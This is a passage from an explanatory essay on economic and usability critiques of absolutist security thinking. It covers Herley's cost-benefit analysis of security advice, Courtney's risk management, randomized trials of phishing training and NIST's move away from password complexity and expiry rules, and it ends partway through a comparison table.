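# Economic and usability critiques of absolutist security thinking, and what they imply for AI alignment

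## What is absolutist security thinking, and who objects to it?

Absolutist security thinking is the view that a computer system is secure only if its defenders block every possible attack, however much money or effort that takes. Hardly anyone would endorse the view in that form, but much security advice makes sense only if something close to it is true. Since the 1970s, some security specialists have argued that it wastes effort and can leave systems less safe than a more modest aim would. The dispute also matters for AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, because some alignment researchers want to adopt computer security's strictest standards.

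An ordinary warning box shows what the specialists object to. When an office worker opens a file from a colleague, a box warns her that it came from the internet and may be harmful, and asks whether to continue. She has seen the box several hundred times and nothing bad has followed, so she clicks OK. Butler Lampson (2009), a technical fellow at Microsoft, wrote that most users had learned the rule "Say OK to any question about security." The warning does give users a chance to stop before they open a harmful file, but its designers have not counted the time it takes from people whose files were fine, or how several hundred false alarms make users likely to ignore a true one. Lampson thought that users who ignored or dodged security measures were "probably doing the right thing", given how hard the measures were to use. Cormac Herley, another Microsoft researcher, has tried to support that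 judgment with numbers.

### The binary model

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) sets out the binary model of security, the formal version of the absolutist view. A defender, Alice, faces an attacker, Mallory, who has Q possible attacks. Suppose, unrealistically, that Q is finite and that both of them know the full list of attacks. Blocking all Q attacks is sufficient to keep Mallory out. It is also necessary if he keeps trying until an attack works or the list runs out, because a single unblocked attack will then let him in.

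In symbols, let b_k be 1 if Alice blocks attack k and 0 if she does not. Her security is then the product b_0 × b_1 × … × b_(Q−1), which is 1 if every term is 1 and 0 otherwise. A defender who has closed 99 holes out of 100 scores the same as one who has closed none. Closing a hole gains her nothing unless she has already closed all the others, so under this model almost every security measure ever installed was worthless when it was installed. The model also gives her no way to set priorities. In Herley's example, she must choose between guarding against keyloggers (programs that record what a person types) and guarding against someone who looks over her shoulder, and the model gives no basis for calling either the bigger threat. As Lampson had written earlier, "There's no resting place on the road to perfection." Real lists of attacks keep growing and include some that no defender has heard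 of, so she has no hope of blocking them all.

Absolutist thinking is still right for some problems, such as designing protocols. A protocol is a fixed set of rules by which two machines exchange messages, for instance to agree on a secret key. Its designer will never meet most of the people who use it and cannot know whether they will send recipes or military orders. If she can show that no sequence of forged or repeated messages breaks the protocol, the result holds for all of them, and she doesn't have to guess anyone's budget or motives. Herley grants that a general solution, where one exists, is far more powerful than a collection of solutions to particular cases.

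The model leaves out what Alice's property is worth, what each attack costs Mallory, and how he chose her. That may not matter with one Alice, but Herley was writing about two billion internet users. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, there would be a thousand users for each attacker, so most users cannot have their own Mallory working through the whole list. Most users also neglect most precautions without coming to regular harm, which would be very hard to explain if the model held for everyone.

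Herley doubts that anyone is really an absolutist, in the sense of believing that all effort short of perfection is wasted. He quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider, for whom a secure system must defend against "all possible attacks", including unknown ones. He also quotes Pfleeger and Pfleeger, who warn in a popular textbook that an intruder will use any means available, but add that people should protect things to a degree consistent with their value. Herley objects that the demand to stop every attack is absolute, the advice to protect things according to their value is vague, and nobody has said when to switch from one to the other. The version of the charge that seems worth keeping is that people start from "block everything" and retreat from it case by case, with no rule for when to do so.

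### Threats, losses, other people's costs

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Murray (2010), a security specialist formerly at IBM, remarks in *What does it Mean to Say a System is Trusted?* that anyone can get into the newspapers by announcing that no system is secure, and that this helps nobody. On the same blog, Murray gives an example of what happens without a threat model. The researcher Wim van Eck had shown that television equipment could pick up the radiation from a computer screen and display its contents at a distance, and his work received enthusiastic press coverage. Murray bought a copy of the equipment and gave it to two IBM engineers, who assured him that repeating the result would be easy. They produced an image on a screen two metres away that was plainly related to the original, but nobody could properly read it.

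Murray's verdict was "a vulnerability without a threat", because nearly every target has an easier way in. He makes an exception for a very sensitive system that has a nation state as an enemy and no weaker point elsewhere. One half-finished replication is weak evidence of what an intelligence service could manage, and the engineers thought they would succeed with more time. His conclusion still holds, because most threat models shouldn't include an intelligence service.

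Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a stolen laptop costs a firm $3,000 and thieves take one laptop in fifty each year, the expected loss is $60 per laptop a year. A tracking service at $100 per laptop a year would cost more than the theft it could prevent.

That sum includes only the firm's own money. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision, and externalities are common in computer security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson gives an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but she is unlikely to pay even $1 for software that stops criminals from using it, along with thousands of others, to flood Amazon with traffic. Skipping a precaution can therefore be in a user's own interest and still leave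 other people worse off. Critics who side with the user facing the warning box need to address this harm to others, not just point out that she acted rationally.

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, rather than how it is meant to work. In a draft textbook, Schneider (2007) says that a trustworthy system must do everything its users expect and nothing else, even under attack. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), explains why the second requirement is much harder to meet. Programs with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use reaches very few of a program's possible states, and attackers look for the others. People with this mindset need not be absolutists, since they can find a hole and decide it is not worth closing. But it is easy to go from this mindset to absolutism. Murray noticed that engineers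 tend to assume that if an attack is feasible, somebody will use it.

### The first objections

The dissent came from three fields, and people in each would evaluate the warning box differently. Usable security researchers would count the time and attention it takes from everyone who sees it. Security economists would ask who chose to show it and who bears the loss if the file is harmful. A risk manager would compare the losses the box prevents with its costs, and remove it if the costs were higher.

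The first objections came from risk management. In *Security risk assessment in electronic data processing systems* (1977), Robert Courtney of IBM argued that an organization should choose the safeguards, including insurance, that bring its risk within tolerable limits at the lowest cost. A safeguard's benefit is the risk it removes, so the organization has to quantify the risk first. His procedure became the basis of the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which was meant to help American federal agencies strike "an economic balance" between risks and the cost of protection. The Bureau wanted each agency to begin with the threats to its own site. A tornado, for example, is a real possibility on the interior plains but a remote one in most coastal regions.

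The USENIX slide *Courtney's Laws* summarizes Courtney's position in three rules. The first is that nobody can say anything useful about security without naming the application and environment in question. The second is "Never spend more money eliminating a vulnerability than tolerating it will cost you." The third is that management can solve technical problems, but technology cannot solve management problems.

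The spending rule sets only a ceiling. If a flaw costs $10,000 a year to tolerate, the rule forbids spending more than $10,000 a year on it. The 1977 paper sets a stricter test, under which a safeguard must cost less than the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. A safeguard that prevents half of the $10,000 loss is therefore worth at most $5,000 a year. Under the binary model, the same safeguard would leave Alice exactly as insecure as before.

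Murray, who calls the rule about application and environment his touchstone, recalls an encounter with the opposite view. In 1968 or 1969 he described to Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the access controls he had built for an internal IBM system. It was designed for 5,000 users, none of whom could write programs on it. Ware dismissed the work as trivial because it did not cover the general case, in which any user can write and run any program. Murray says his system was the largest of its kind and that it worked. The only source for this story is Murray's own account, given some forty years later, but it is a clear example of judging a particular system by a standard made for all systems.

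In a 1988 article reprinted in *Computer Security* (Swanson and Lennon, 1991), Courtney also argued that the departments using the data should specify and pay for security controls, instead of leaving those decisions to the computer staff. Departments would then bear the expense of excessive controls and answer for losses from inadequate ones. He wrote that mistakes caused between 50% and 80% of data security losses, and that dishonest people would never cause as much loss as incompetent ones. The figure rests on a survey in which 2,500 organizations ranked their own losses, and Courtney admitted that hard data on mistakes were almost impossible to collect. Perhaps the most anti-absolutist sentence in this literature is the article's definition of integrity as "the property of being no worse than thought to be", which a flawed system can meet if its owners know the flaws.

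Budgets of this kind usually leave out the effort of the people who have to follow the rules. Usable security began as a response to that omission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The user is not the enemy*, the telephone company BT was alarmed by the rising cost of its help desks and asked the researcher Angela Sasse to find out why its staff had so much trouble with passwords. She concluded that the password rules were too difficult for people to cope with, and published this finding with Anne Adams in 1999 as "Users Are Not the Enemy". Adams and Sasse argued that people often write passwords down because they can't follow the rules and also get their work done, and that stricter rules make them do it more. Security departments had assumed that these people were careless by nature.

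This undermines the binary model in a different way from anything in Courtney. The model treats each of Alice's blocks as independent of the rest, so adding one can never hurt. If Adams and Sasse are right, blocks interfere with each other. A password rule meant to close one hole can open another by leading users to write their passwords on sticky notes.

After Adams and Sasse's critique based on usability, Anderson made one based on incentives in a 2001 paper. He claimed that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as missing technology does, and he began with fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American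 banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The four countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test. Still, the banks with more fraud were already spending more on security, so "block more attacks" is a poor diagnosis of their problem.

Lampson draws on all three fields; his 2009 article cites both Adams and Sasse and Anderson. In the 2004 article he asks why people put up with such poor security in the physical world, where breaking into a house is easy, and answers that security there depends on value, locks and punishment. Locks keep out casual intruders, and the chance of jail deters most of the others. Perfect defenses exist, but they cost too much. Banks can make safe deposit boxes very hard to rob, yet people use them only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace. Credit card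 companies accept some fraud as a cost of doing business.

Lampson argues that people expected better of computers partly because software never wears out and nobody can take a drill to it, which makes perfect security seem attainable. The field also grew up serving national security, where mistakes matter more, and people in it saw it as an offshoot of cryptography, which can be nearly perfect. But whole secure systems are complicated, so they have bugs, and security gets in the way of other things people want. Lampson concludes that the main reason "real" security does not exist is that people do not buy it, because the danger is small and security is inconvenient.

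Low spending on security shows at most that the danger to the buyer is small, because buyers may not pay to protect others. Varian's computer owner, for example, will not pay $1 to protect Amazon, however great the danger to Amazon is.

### What the critics would still defend

All of these people worked on protecting systems, and none of them thinks attacks are rare or harmless. Anderson begins *Economics and Security Resource Page* by asking whether society spends too little or too much on keeping hackers out, or spends on the wrong things. Herley wants everyone to defend against scalable attacks, whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, such as a fraudulent email sent to millions of people. Murray worries little about radiation from screens, but tells large companies with valuable intellectual property that nation states are probably after them and that "hit and miss" security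 is not good enough.

Anderson is as pessimistic about the power of attackers as any absolutist. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year testing finds about one. A defender who spends ten million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is roughly 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take a hundred million hours, so the correction strengthens his case.) Finding bugs one at a time therefore cannot secure anything large and complex. He sees more hope in a compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once, or in making the security-critical part of a system so small that its defenders can find everything wrong with it. He doubts that vendors will do the second soon, because it would make work harder for the application developers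 they need to attract.

In his 2004 article, Lampson grants that a determined and competent attacker could destroy most of the information on almost any computer then in use, or on millions of them at once. People lived with this because little damage had resulted. He also accepts that national security differs from the situation of shops and card companies, because the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker. He measures risk as the probability of a loss times the cost of recovering from it, which can't be calculated for a loss from which nobody can recover.

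## When is it rational to ignore security advice?

Lampson guessed that people who dodge security measures are probably right to do so, but he didn't quantify the effort or the benefit. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) quantifies both for ordinary internet users. Everybody who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it, usually every day, but it benefits only those who would otherwise have become victims, a small fraction of users for most attacks. Even perfect advice can therefore be worth no more than the harm that victims now suffer.

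Let p be the fraction of users who fall victim to some attack in a year, and H the harm to each victim. Advice that lowers p by Δp brings the average user a benefit of Δp × H. If following it costs her ΔCost in extra effort, it is worth following only if

ΔCost < Δp × H.

This is Courtney's test for a safeguard, with users' time in place of a firm's money. Herley thinks people who write advice usually require only that Δp not be negative, a much weaker test that almost any precaution passes. If ΔCost is greater than p × H, the total harm from the attack, then following the advice harms users more than the attack would, even if the advice works perfectly.

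Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. A daily precaution against this attack saves users time overall only if it takes less than that.

The "externalities" of the title are the effort that advice imposes on its readers, which Herley compares to the time recipients lose to spam. One campaign of 350 million messages brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about ten times the spammer's sales. Like the spammer, a security department that sends every user a new rule doesn't pay for the time they spend on it.

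### Reading web addresses

Phishing is the use of fake emails or websites to trick people into giving up passwords and other secrets. The usual advice in 2009 was to read a site's address before typing anything into the site. At first, experts told users to distrust addresses made only of numbers, because early phishing sites often had them. Phishers then registered near-copies of real names, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and later put a bank's whole real address at the start of a longer one that they controlled. Each trick required another rule, and the rules had exceptions. For example, Bank of Ireland ran its online banking at an address that did not contain the bank's name. A user who mastered all of this could spot some bad sites but could never be sure that a site was good. Checking addresses was also only one of the 51 security tips that US-CERT, the American government's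 computer emergency team, offered end users, and each tip led to at least a page of text.

Herley took the share of users whom phishers caught each year as 0.37% and assumed ten hours of cleanup per victim. The expected loss is then 0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes per user per year. If reading addresses takes one minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times the harm it is meant to prevent. In money, he valued the time of 180 million online American adults at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, so that an hour of everyone's time came to $2.6 billion. The minute a day then costs $15.9 billion a year, and the cleanup time it might save is worth $96 million. (He also says that advice which halves the risk must take less than 0.36 seconds a day. That is the limit for advice which removes the risk completely, and for half the risk it would be 0.18 seconds.)

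The 2.22 minutes leave out the stolen money. Herley and a colleague had estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which equals less than a minute and a half of a user's time at the same hourly rate. With that added, the advice would still cost about a hundred times as much as the harm.

The minute a day is a weaker input, because Herley assumed it rather than measuring it. A user might check addresses only when an unexpected message tells her to log in. If she does this ten times a year for five seconds each, she spends 50 seconds a year, and the habit passes Herley's test if it removes about 38% of her risk. So checking the address when an email sends you to a login page may be good advice, even though checking every address is bad advice.

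Herley also argues that specialists and users disagree so much because specialists tend to describe the harm to a victim, while users respond to the average harm. The harm to a victim is 1/p times the average, where p is the share of users who become victims. For phishing, the ratio is 1/0.0037, or 270. For some warnings it is larger still. Browsers warn users when a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, is out of date or doesn't match. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone, because phishing sites of the time almost never used certificates. Honest sites with badly kept certificates set off the warnings instead. Adams and Sasse had wanted security departments to teach users more about the threats, but Herley thinks the specialists misjudge them.

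He states in a note that he does not conclude people should ignore all advice. He thinks most advice has some benefit, but he wants its writers to withdraw the rules that are no longer worth following, rank the others, and aim them at the people most at risk.

### The compliance budget

Herley's test treats each rule separately, but people have to follow many at once. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The main factors were the burdens and benefits, actual and expected, to the employee personally. People complied up to a point and then increasingly stopped. The compliance budget is the limited effort a person will put into security rules before ignoring further ones. One rule that employees routinely ignored, to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and portable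 drives, is hard to call pointless. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke rules that seemed to conflict with getting their work done.

Interviews like these show what reasons people give, but not how many minutes the budget contains or whether it is the same size for a nurse and an accountant. But if anything like a budget exists, passing Herley's test is not enough to make a rule worth issuing. Suppose an employee will spend five minutes a week on security. She already follows a rule that takes four minutes and saves her ten on average. Her employer adds a rule that takes three minutes and saves five. Both rules pass the test, but she doesn't have time for both, and if she replaces the old one with the new one, she is worse off by four minutes a week. The person who wrote the new rule sees only that it works. Herley compares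 the result to villagers overgrazing a common pasture, where each has good reasons to add an animal but together they ruin the grass.

### An experiment with real money

Herley saw that users ignored advice that was not worth following, and inferred that they were rational. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this more directly in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*. They recruited 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each an account at a simulated bank with up to $5 of real money. Some started with $5 and had to log in every day to keep it. Others started with $1 and earned another $1 for each day they logged in.

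On the site, each worker saw the risk that a hacker would empty the account, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. The workers knew that the hacker was a program that drew random numbers. The site then offered two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to the user's phone as well as a password, and listed the share of hacks it would stop as either 50% or 90%. After the five-day game, the researchers invited the workers to play again under newly assigned conditions. Of the 150 workers, 125 finished the first round and 107 finished the second.

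A choice counted as utility-optimal if the worker turned the protection on when it was worth more than the time it took and left it off otherwise. At a 1% risk and 50% protection, the protection was worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $5, or 2.5 cents, the value of 18 seconds of a worker's time at the estimated wage of $4.97 an hour. At a 50% risk and 90% protection, it was worth $2.25, or 27 minutes. The formula counts the risk once, although the paper describes a draw every evening, so it may understate what the protection was worth.

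By this measure, 48% of the workers chose well in the first round and 58% in the second. Choosing at random between the two options would have given 50%. But the workers did better when the risk was higher. In the first round, 33% chose well in the lowest-risk conditions, 48% in the middle ones and 63% in the highest. In the second round, the figures were 46%, 58% and 75%.

The mistakes in the lowest-risk conditions fit poorly with Herley's argument. Protection was never worthwhile there, yet two-thirds of these workers turned it on. (That figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own statistical model. It implies that about as many people turned protection on at the lowest risk as at the highest, but in the model they do so more often as the stated risk rises.) Habit mattered more than any of the stated risks. The odds of turning protection on in the second round were 83 times higher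 for people who had done so in the first, even though the researchers had assigned them a new risk at random.

Redmiles and colleagues conclude that users are "boundedly" rational, meaning that they take some of the costs and risks into account, but not all. Their evidence doesn't challenge Herley's arithmetic, but it counts against his further claim that users understand the risks better than specialists do. The workers in the study were told the exact risk, which real users are not, and many still chose badly. However, people playing for $5 over five days may think less carefully than people protecting their savings.

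The researchers also estimated the effect of Mechanical Turk offering this protection to all its workers. They assumed a yearly risk of 20% for the quarter of workers with weak passwords and 1% for the rest, figures they admit are arbitrary. If everyone used the protection, every 1,000 workers would spend time worth $275 to prevent $148 of losses. If only those who stood to gain used it, they would spend time worth $32 to prevent $128 of losses. Herley's test uses averages, so a rule can fail it for the whole population and still be good advice for the people with the most to lose.

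### Trials of phishing training

Many employers have taken the opposite approach to Herley's and tried to teach security advice better. In embedded training, they send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Two large randomized trials have measured the effect of this training on Δp, a quantity Herley had to assume.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them were shown an optional training page if they fell for one. The half with training clicked more often, 3,593 times against 3,087 (roughly 6.1% of emails against 5.2%), and took dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, more often too (2,730 times against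 2,155).

A possible reason is that the training page made people feel safe. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had this effect, and some may have thought that the company had just protected them from a real attack. This explanation is a guess, because the questionnaire had only 151 complete answers. The trial did not test compulsory training.

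Two other measures in the same trial did much better. The company put a short warning on top of the simulated emails for a third of the employees and a longer one for another third. Employees without a warning clicked 3,964 times, those with the short one 1,427 times and those with the long one 1,289 times. This doesn't necessarily contradict what the critics say about warning boxes, because the warnings appeared only on the simulated phishing emails and never on legitimate ones. Employees therefore had no chance to learn what Lampson's office workers had learned, that a warning usually means nothing.

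The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes, and in the last five months the reports were enough to identify 252 real phishing campaigns. Staff had to review only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. In Herley's terms, the benefit is unusually large for the effort, because a minority of willing employees spend a few seconds each and everyone else benefits too.

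The second trial took place at UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees. The hospital randomly assigned them to a control group, who saw only an error page if they clicked the link, or to one of four training groups, who saw a lesson instead. The lesson was a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had fooled the employee.

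Training helped only a little here. The trained groups fell for the emails at a rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's required annual security course made no measurable difference, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

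One explanation is that few employees read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Among employees who received an interactive lesson, those who finished it had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who didn't, but the employees who chose to finish may already have been more careful. Employees who finished several read-only lessons did worse with each one, perhaps only because they had to keep falling for phishing emails to keep receiving lessons.

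Earlier studies were mostly more favorable to training, but many took place in laboratories, where volunteers might spend 15 minutes on the material. Others compared click rates before and after training without an untrained group, so a drop in clicks could be mistaken for learning if the later emails were less convincing. The newer *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) may have this problem. It sent more than 13,000 simulated emails during 2024 and took a baseline in January, before any compulsory training, but nobody received the same email twice. Unless it also had an untrained group, a fall from January's click rate would not show that the training had worked.

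A follow-up by Lain and a partly different team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find small improvements from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, the trained employees did no better than others who had only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again. That suggests the improvement came mostly from being reminded, and that the lesson added little. Different content might still help. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier field experiments, including one from 2017 with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness-based training made people less likely to fall for phishing than either rule-based training or none. That study was much smaller than the two large trials, so its result would need to be repeated at their scale.

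Ho and colleagues think an organization with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures, such as a password manager that fills in a password only on the site it belongs to. The password manager checks the address every time, a chore Herley thought users were right to refuse.

### Old figures and other people's losses

Herley's figures date from 2009 or earlier, and phishing has changed since then, but no plausible update would reverse the result for his main example. If each victim spends ten hours on cleanup, a precaution that takes a minute a day would break even only if phishers caught 61% of users every year. At his rate of 0.37%, each victim would have to lose about 1,640 hours, or 41 working weeks, for the precaution to break even. The age of the figures is a real problem for precautions that take a few seconds a month, because the result there could easily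 go either way.

His value for p is also flawed because it measures how often people became victims while some of them were taking precautions. If everyone stopped taking precautions, more people would fall for phishing, and phishers would have more reason to send it. The ceiling p × H therefore limits the benefit of adding new advice to existing habits, but it doesn't measure what people would lose by giving those habits up.

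Banks also absorbed most of the losses that Herley discussed. In the United States, Regulation E limited a customer's liability for most unauthorized electronic transfers to $50 if she reported the loss within two days, even if she had written her PIN on her card. Several large banks promised to refund everything. The 164-fold result does not depend on these refunds, because it includes only cleanup time. But a customer of the British banks that Anderson described had more reason to be careful. Average losses are also a poor guide for someone who might lose her savings and get nothing back, just as people sensibly pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire.

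Herley treats ignoring security advice as a rational decision by users who have weighed the advice and concluded that following it takes more effort than it is worth. But he also says that nobody has good data on how often most attacks succeed, so users would lack the data they need to weigh the advice well. Some of the studies he cites suggest a simpler explanation. They found that people often did not notice the browser's security signs or did not know what they meant, and people who never saw a warning can't have decided to reject it. It is safer to claim that many users who ignore advice lose little by it, whatever their reasons.

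Harm to others is the most serious problem. Herley's H for phishing includes only the ten hours the victim loses, but a thief may use her password to attack her employer or strangers. If E is the harm to other people from each victim, the test for society becomes ΔCost < Δp × (H + E). On Herley's figures, a habit that took a minute a day and removed the whole risk would break even at an E of about $24,000. Harm that large is easy to believe for a hospital clerk whose password opens patients' records, but hard to believe for someone whose password opens only her own bank account. The clerk's own expected loss is still 2.22 minutes a year, the same as anyone else's.

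Hospitals have a lot to lose this way. In 2023, American health organizations reported over 725 large data breaches covering more than 133 million records, about 180,000 per breach. UC San Diego Health receives some 30 million emails a month, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), and its filter blocks half of them. A filter that worked 99.9% of the time would still let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month. If those were as convincing as the simulated phishing emails, which fooled about 14% of the control group on average, untrained staff would click on roughly 2,060 a month, and training would prevent about 255 of those clicks.

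If one click in 10,000 leads to a breach, training would prevent about one breach every three years. That could well be worth the staff's time, since each breach exposes 180,000 records. The hospital would still have a breach about every five and a half months, compared with every five months without training.

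## Why were complex passwords and forced changes dropped from official guidance?

For decades, most office workers have had to follow two password rules. A composition rule says what a password must contain, such as a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. An expiry rule forces people to choose a new password at intervals, often every 90 days. In 1999, Adams and Sasse blamed rules like these for people writing their passwords on sticky notes, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not advise against both rules until 2017. In 2025 it prohibited them for anyone who claims to follow its guideline. The evidence against expiry is much better than the evidence against composition rules.

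### The 1985 calculation

An article in ACM Queue traces many current password rules to Brand and Makey's *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (1985). The guideline recommended replacing every password at least once a year, mainly because passwords can be stolen without anyone noticing. The longer a password stays in use, the more chances there are for someone to see or copy it.

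They also worked out how long a password must be to withstand guessing. If there are S possible passwords, an attacker can make R guesses a day, and a password lasts L days, his chance of guessing it within its lifetime is

P = (L × R) / S.

In Brand and Makey's worked example, an attacker on a slow telephone line could make 8.5 guesses a minute, or about 4.5 million a year. Keeping his chance of success in a year to one in a million takes 4.5 trillion possible passwords, or 8.94 random letters, which rounds up to nine. Changing passwords every six months would reduce this to 8.72 letters, which also rounds up to nine. Brand and Makey remarked that password lifetime was "not the critical factor" here, provided people changed their passwords once a year. By their formula, adding a tenth letter would help as much as changing passwords every two weeks.

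The formula also makes expiry look better than it is, because an attacker who fails to guess one password can keep guessing at the next. If p is the attacker's chance of guessing a password that never changes within a year, one change halfway through lowers that chance to 1 − (1 − p/2)², which is p − p²/4. When p is one in a million, the change reduces the chance by one in four trillion. Expiry helps most when p is 1, meaning the attacker has just enough time to try every possible password in the year. One change then cuts the chance from 100% to 75%, and more changes can't lower it below 63%.

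All of this assumes random passwords. Brand and Makey wanted the computer to generate every password, because many passwords that people made up were "particularly easy to guess". After a forced change, a thief who had the old password could not use it to guess the new one. Organizations that kept the forced changes but let people choose their own passwords lost that guarantee.

### NIST's entropy estimates

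*NIST, Passwords and Entropy* (lukenotricks, 2009) explains that composition rules are supposed to stop users from choosing from only a small fraction of the possible passwords. The early versions of NIST's guideline, SP 800-63, quantified this with entropy, a measure of how hard something is to guess. A password with n bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random pick from 2ⁿ possibilities.

According to the encyclopedia article *Password strength*, NIST estimated that an eight-character password chosen freely by its user had 18 bits of entropy, 4 for the first character and 2 for each of the others. A composition rule added 6 bits and a dictionary check added up to 6 more, for a total of up to 30. *Password Entropy*, a lesson page, gives a NIST recipe for reaching 30 bits. Eight truly random keyboard characters would have 52. NIST's estimates were rules of thumb, and it conceded that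 it had little information on the passwords people really chose.

Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) reported that NIST's lowest assurance level allowed an attacker at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing a password over its lifetime. A 24-bit password, with the composition bonus but no dictionary check, could therefore withstand 16,384 guesses. California State University San Marcos's *Access Control Appendix A* lists settings that qualify, including a 90-day lifetime with a 25-minute lockout after three failed logins, and a 180-day lifetime with a 50-minute lockout. Both allow an attacker 15,552 guesses. The university could therefore double the lifetime by doubling the lockout, which would make password changes less frequent for everyone and inconvenience only people who mistyped their password three times.

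### Online and offline guessing

Those calculations concern online guessing, in which the attacker tries passwords on the real login page and the server can slow him down or lock him out. Suppose a site allows 100 wrong guesses in total before the owner must prove her identity another way. The attacker then has a 1 in 2,621 chance of guessing an 18-bit password that has no composition bonus, which is already better than NIST's limit. The 6 bits from the bonus would add little protection, because the lockout has already nearly stopped the attack.

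A lockout is less effective against an attacker who tries one popular password on every account. Average entropy is a misleading measure here because the attacker needs only the users who chose common passwords. "Password1!" has a capital, a digit and a symbol, so it passes most composition rules, but it is an obvious first guess. A blocklist stops it directly by refusing passwords known to be common or stolen.

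Servers normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. In offline guessing, an attacker steals the file of hashes and tests guesses on his own computer, where no lockout applies. At a billion guesses a second, he could try every possible 30-bit password in about one second. NIST now requires servers to use a deliberately slow hash, and recommends repeating one common hashing method at least 10,000 times. That would lengthen the search to about three hours, which is still hardly safe.

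Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) show in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* that many passwords can be cracked offline even when they meet composition rules. They obtained 51,141 hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where every password had to have at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. Using two computers, they cracked 31,075 of them, or 61%. The university had used a fast hash without salt (random data added to each password so that an attacker has to work on each one separately), so better storage would have lowered that number. Because everyone at the university was under the same rule, the study doesn't show how many more passwords would have been cracked without it.

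### Guessing the next password

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in expiry. They wanted to know how hard it is for a thief who knows an old password to find a later one. The university made people change their passwords every three months, so each account had a history of 4 to 15 passwords.

The researchers wrote a program that makes small edits to an old password, such as changing the first 1 to a 2 or moving the digits to the front. The most successful version had 534 edits and applied up to three in a row. They tested the program on 7,752 accounts that had a cracked password to start from. It ranked the edits by how often they worked on four-fifths of the accounts, then tried them in roughly that order on the remaining fifth.

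In an offline attack, the program found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds each on average. In an online attack, a version with 50 edits got into 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. (The better-known figure, 17% in under five guesses, uses the average number of guesses among the accounts it got into.) The most successful edit was changing 1 to 2, followed by 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and then ! to @, the next symbol on the top row of an American keyboard.

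People with strong passwords were not much safer. When Zhang and colleagues ranked accounts by NIST's entropy estimate, the program broke 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next fifth, and 40% of the strongest. They suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password don't want to create another three months later. They had not tested this, but if it is right, composition rules make expiry less useful.

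The 41% leaves out 2,622 accounts, most of which had no cracked password at all. If the program had failed on all of them, its success rate would have been about 31%. But the later password was often several changes away from the old one, so a thief going after the next password would probably do better. In *Paper*, a comment on the study, Shostack points to a larger gap: nobody had data comparing break-ins at organizations with different expiry policies. The study shows that expiry often fails to lock a thief out, but it doesn't measure how many break-ins expiry prevents.

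### From "should not" to "shall not"

NIST rewrote its password rules in June 2017. In a list of frequently asked questions, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, it explained that it dropped expiry because people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them, and then make a predictable edit such as increasing a number. Zhang and colleagues had measured this behavior.

NIST addresses its rules to "verifiers", meaning whoever runs the login. The revised edition of July 2025, Revision 4, keeps the direction of the 2017 text and makes it binding:

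| Subject | 2017 | Revision 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | "SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules" | "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" |
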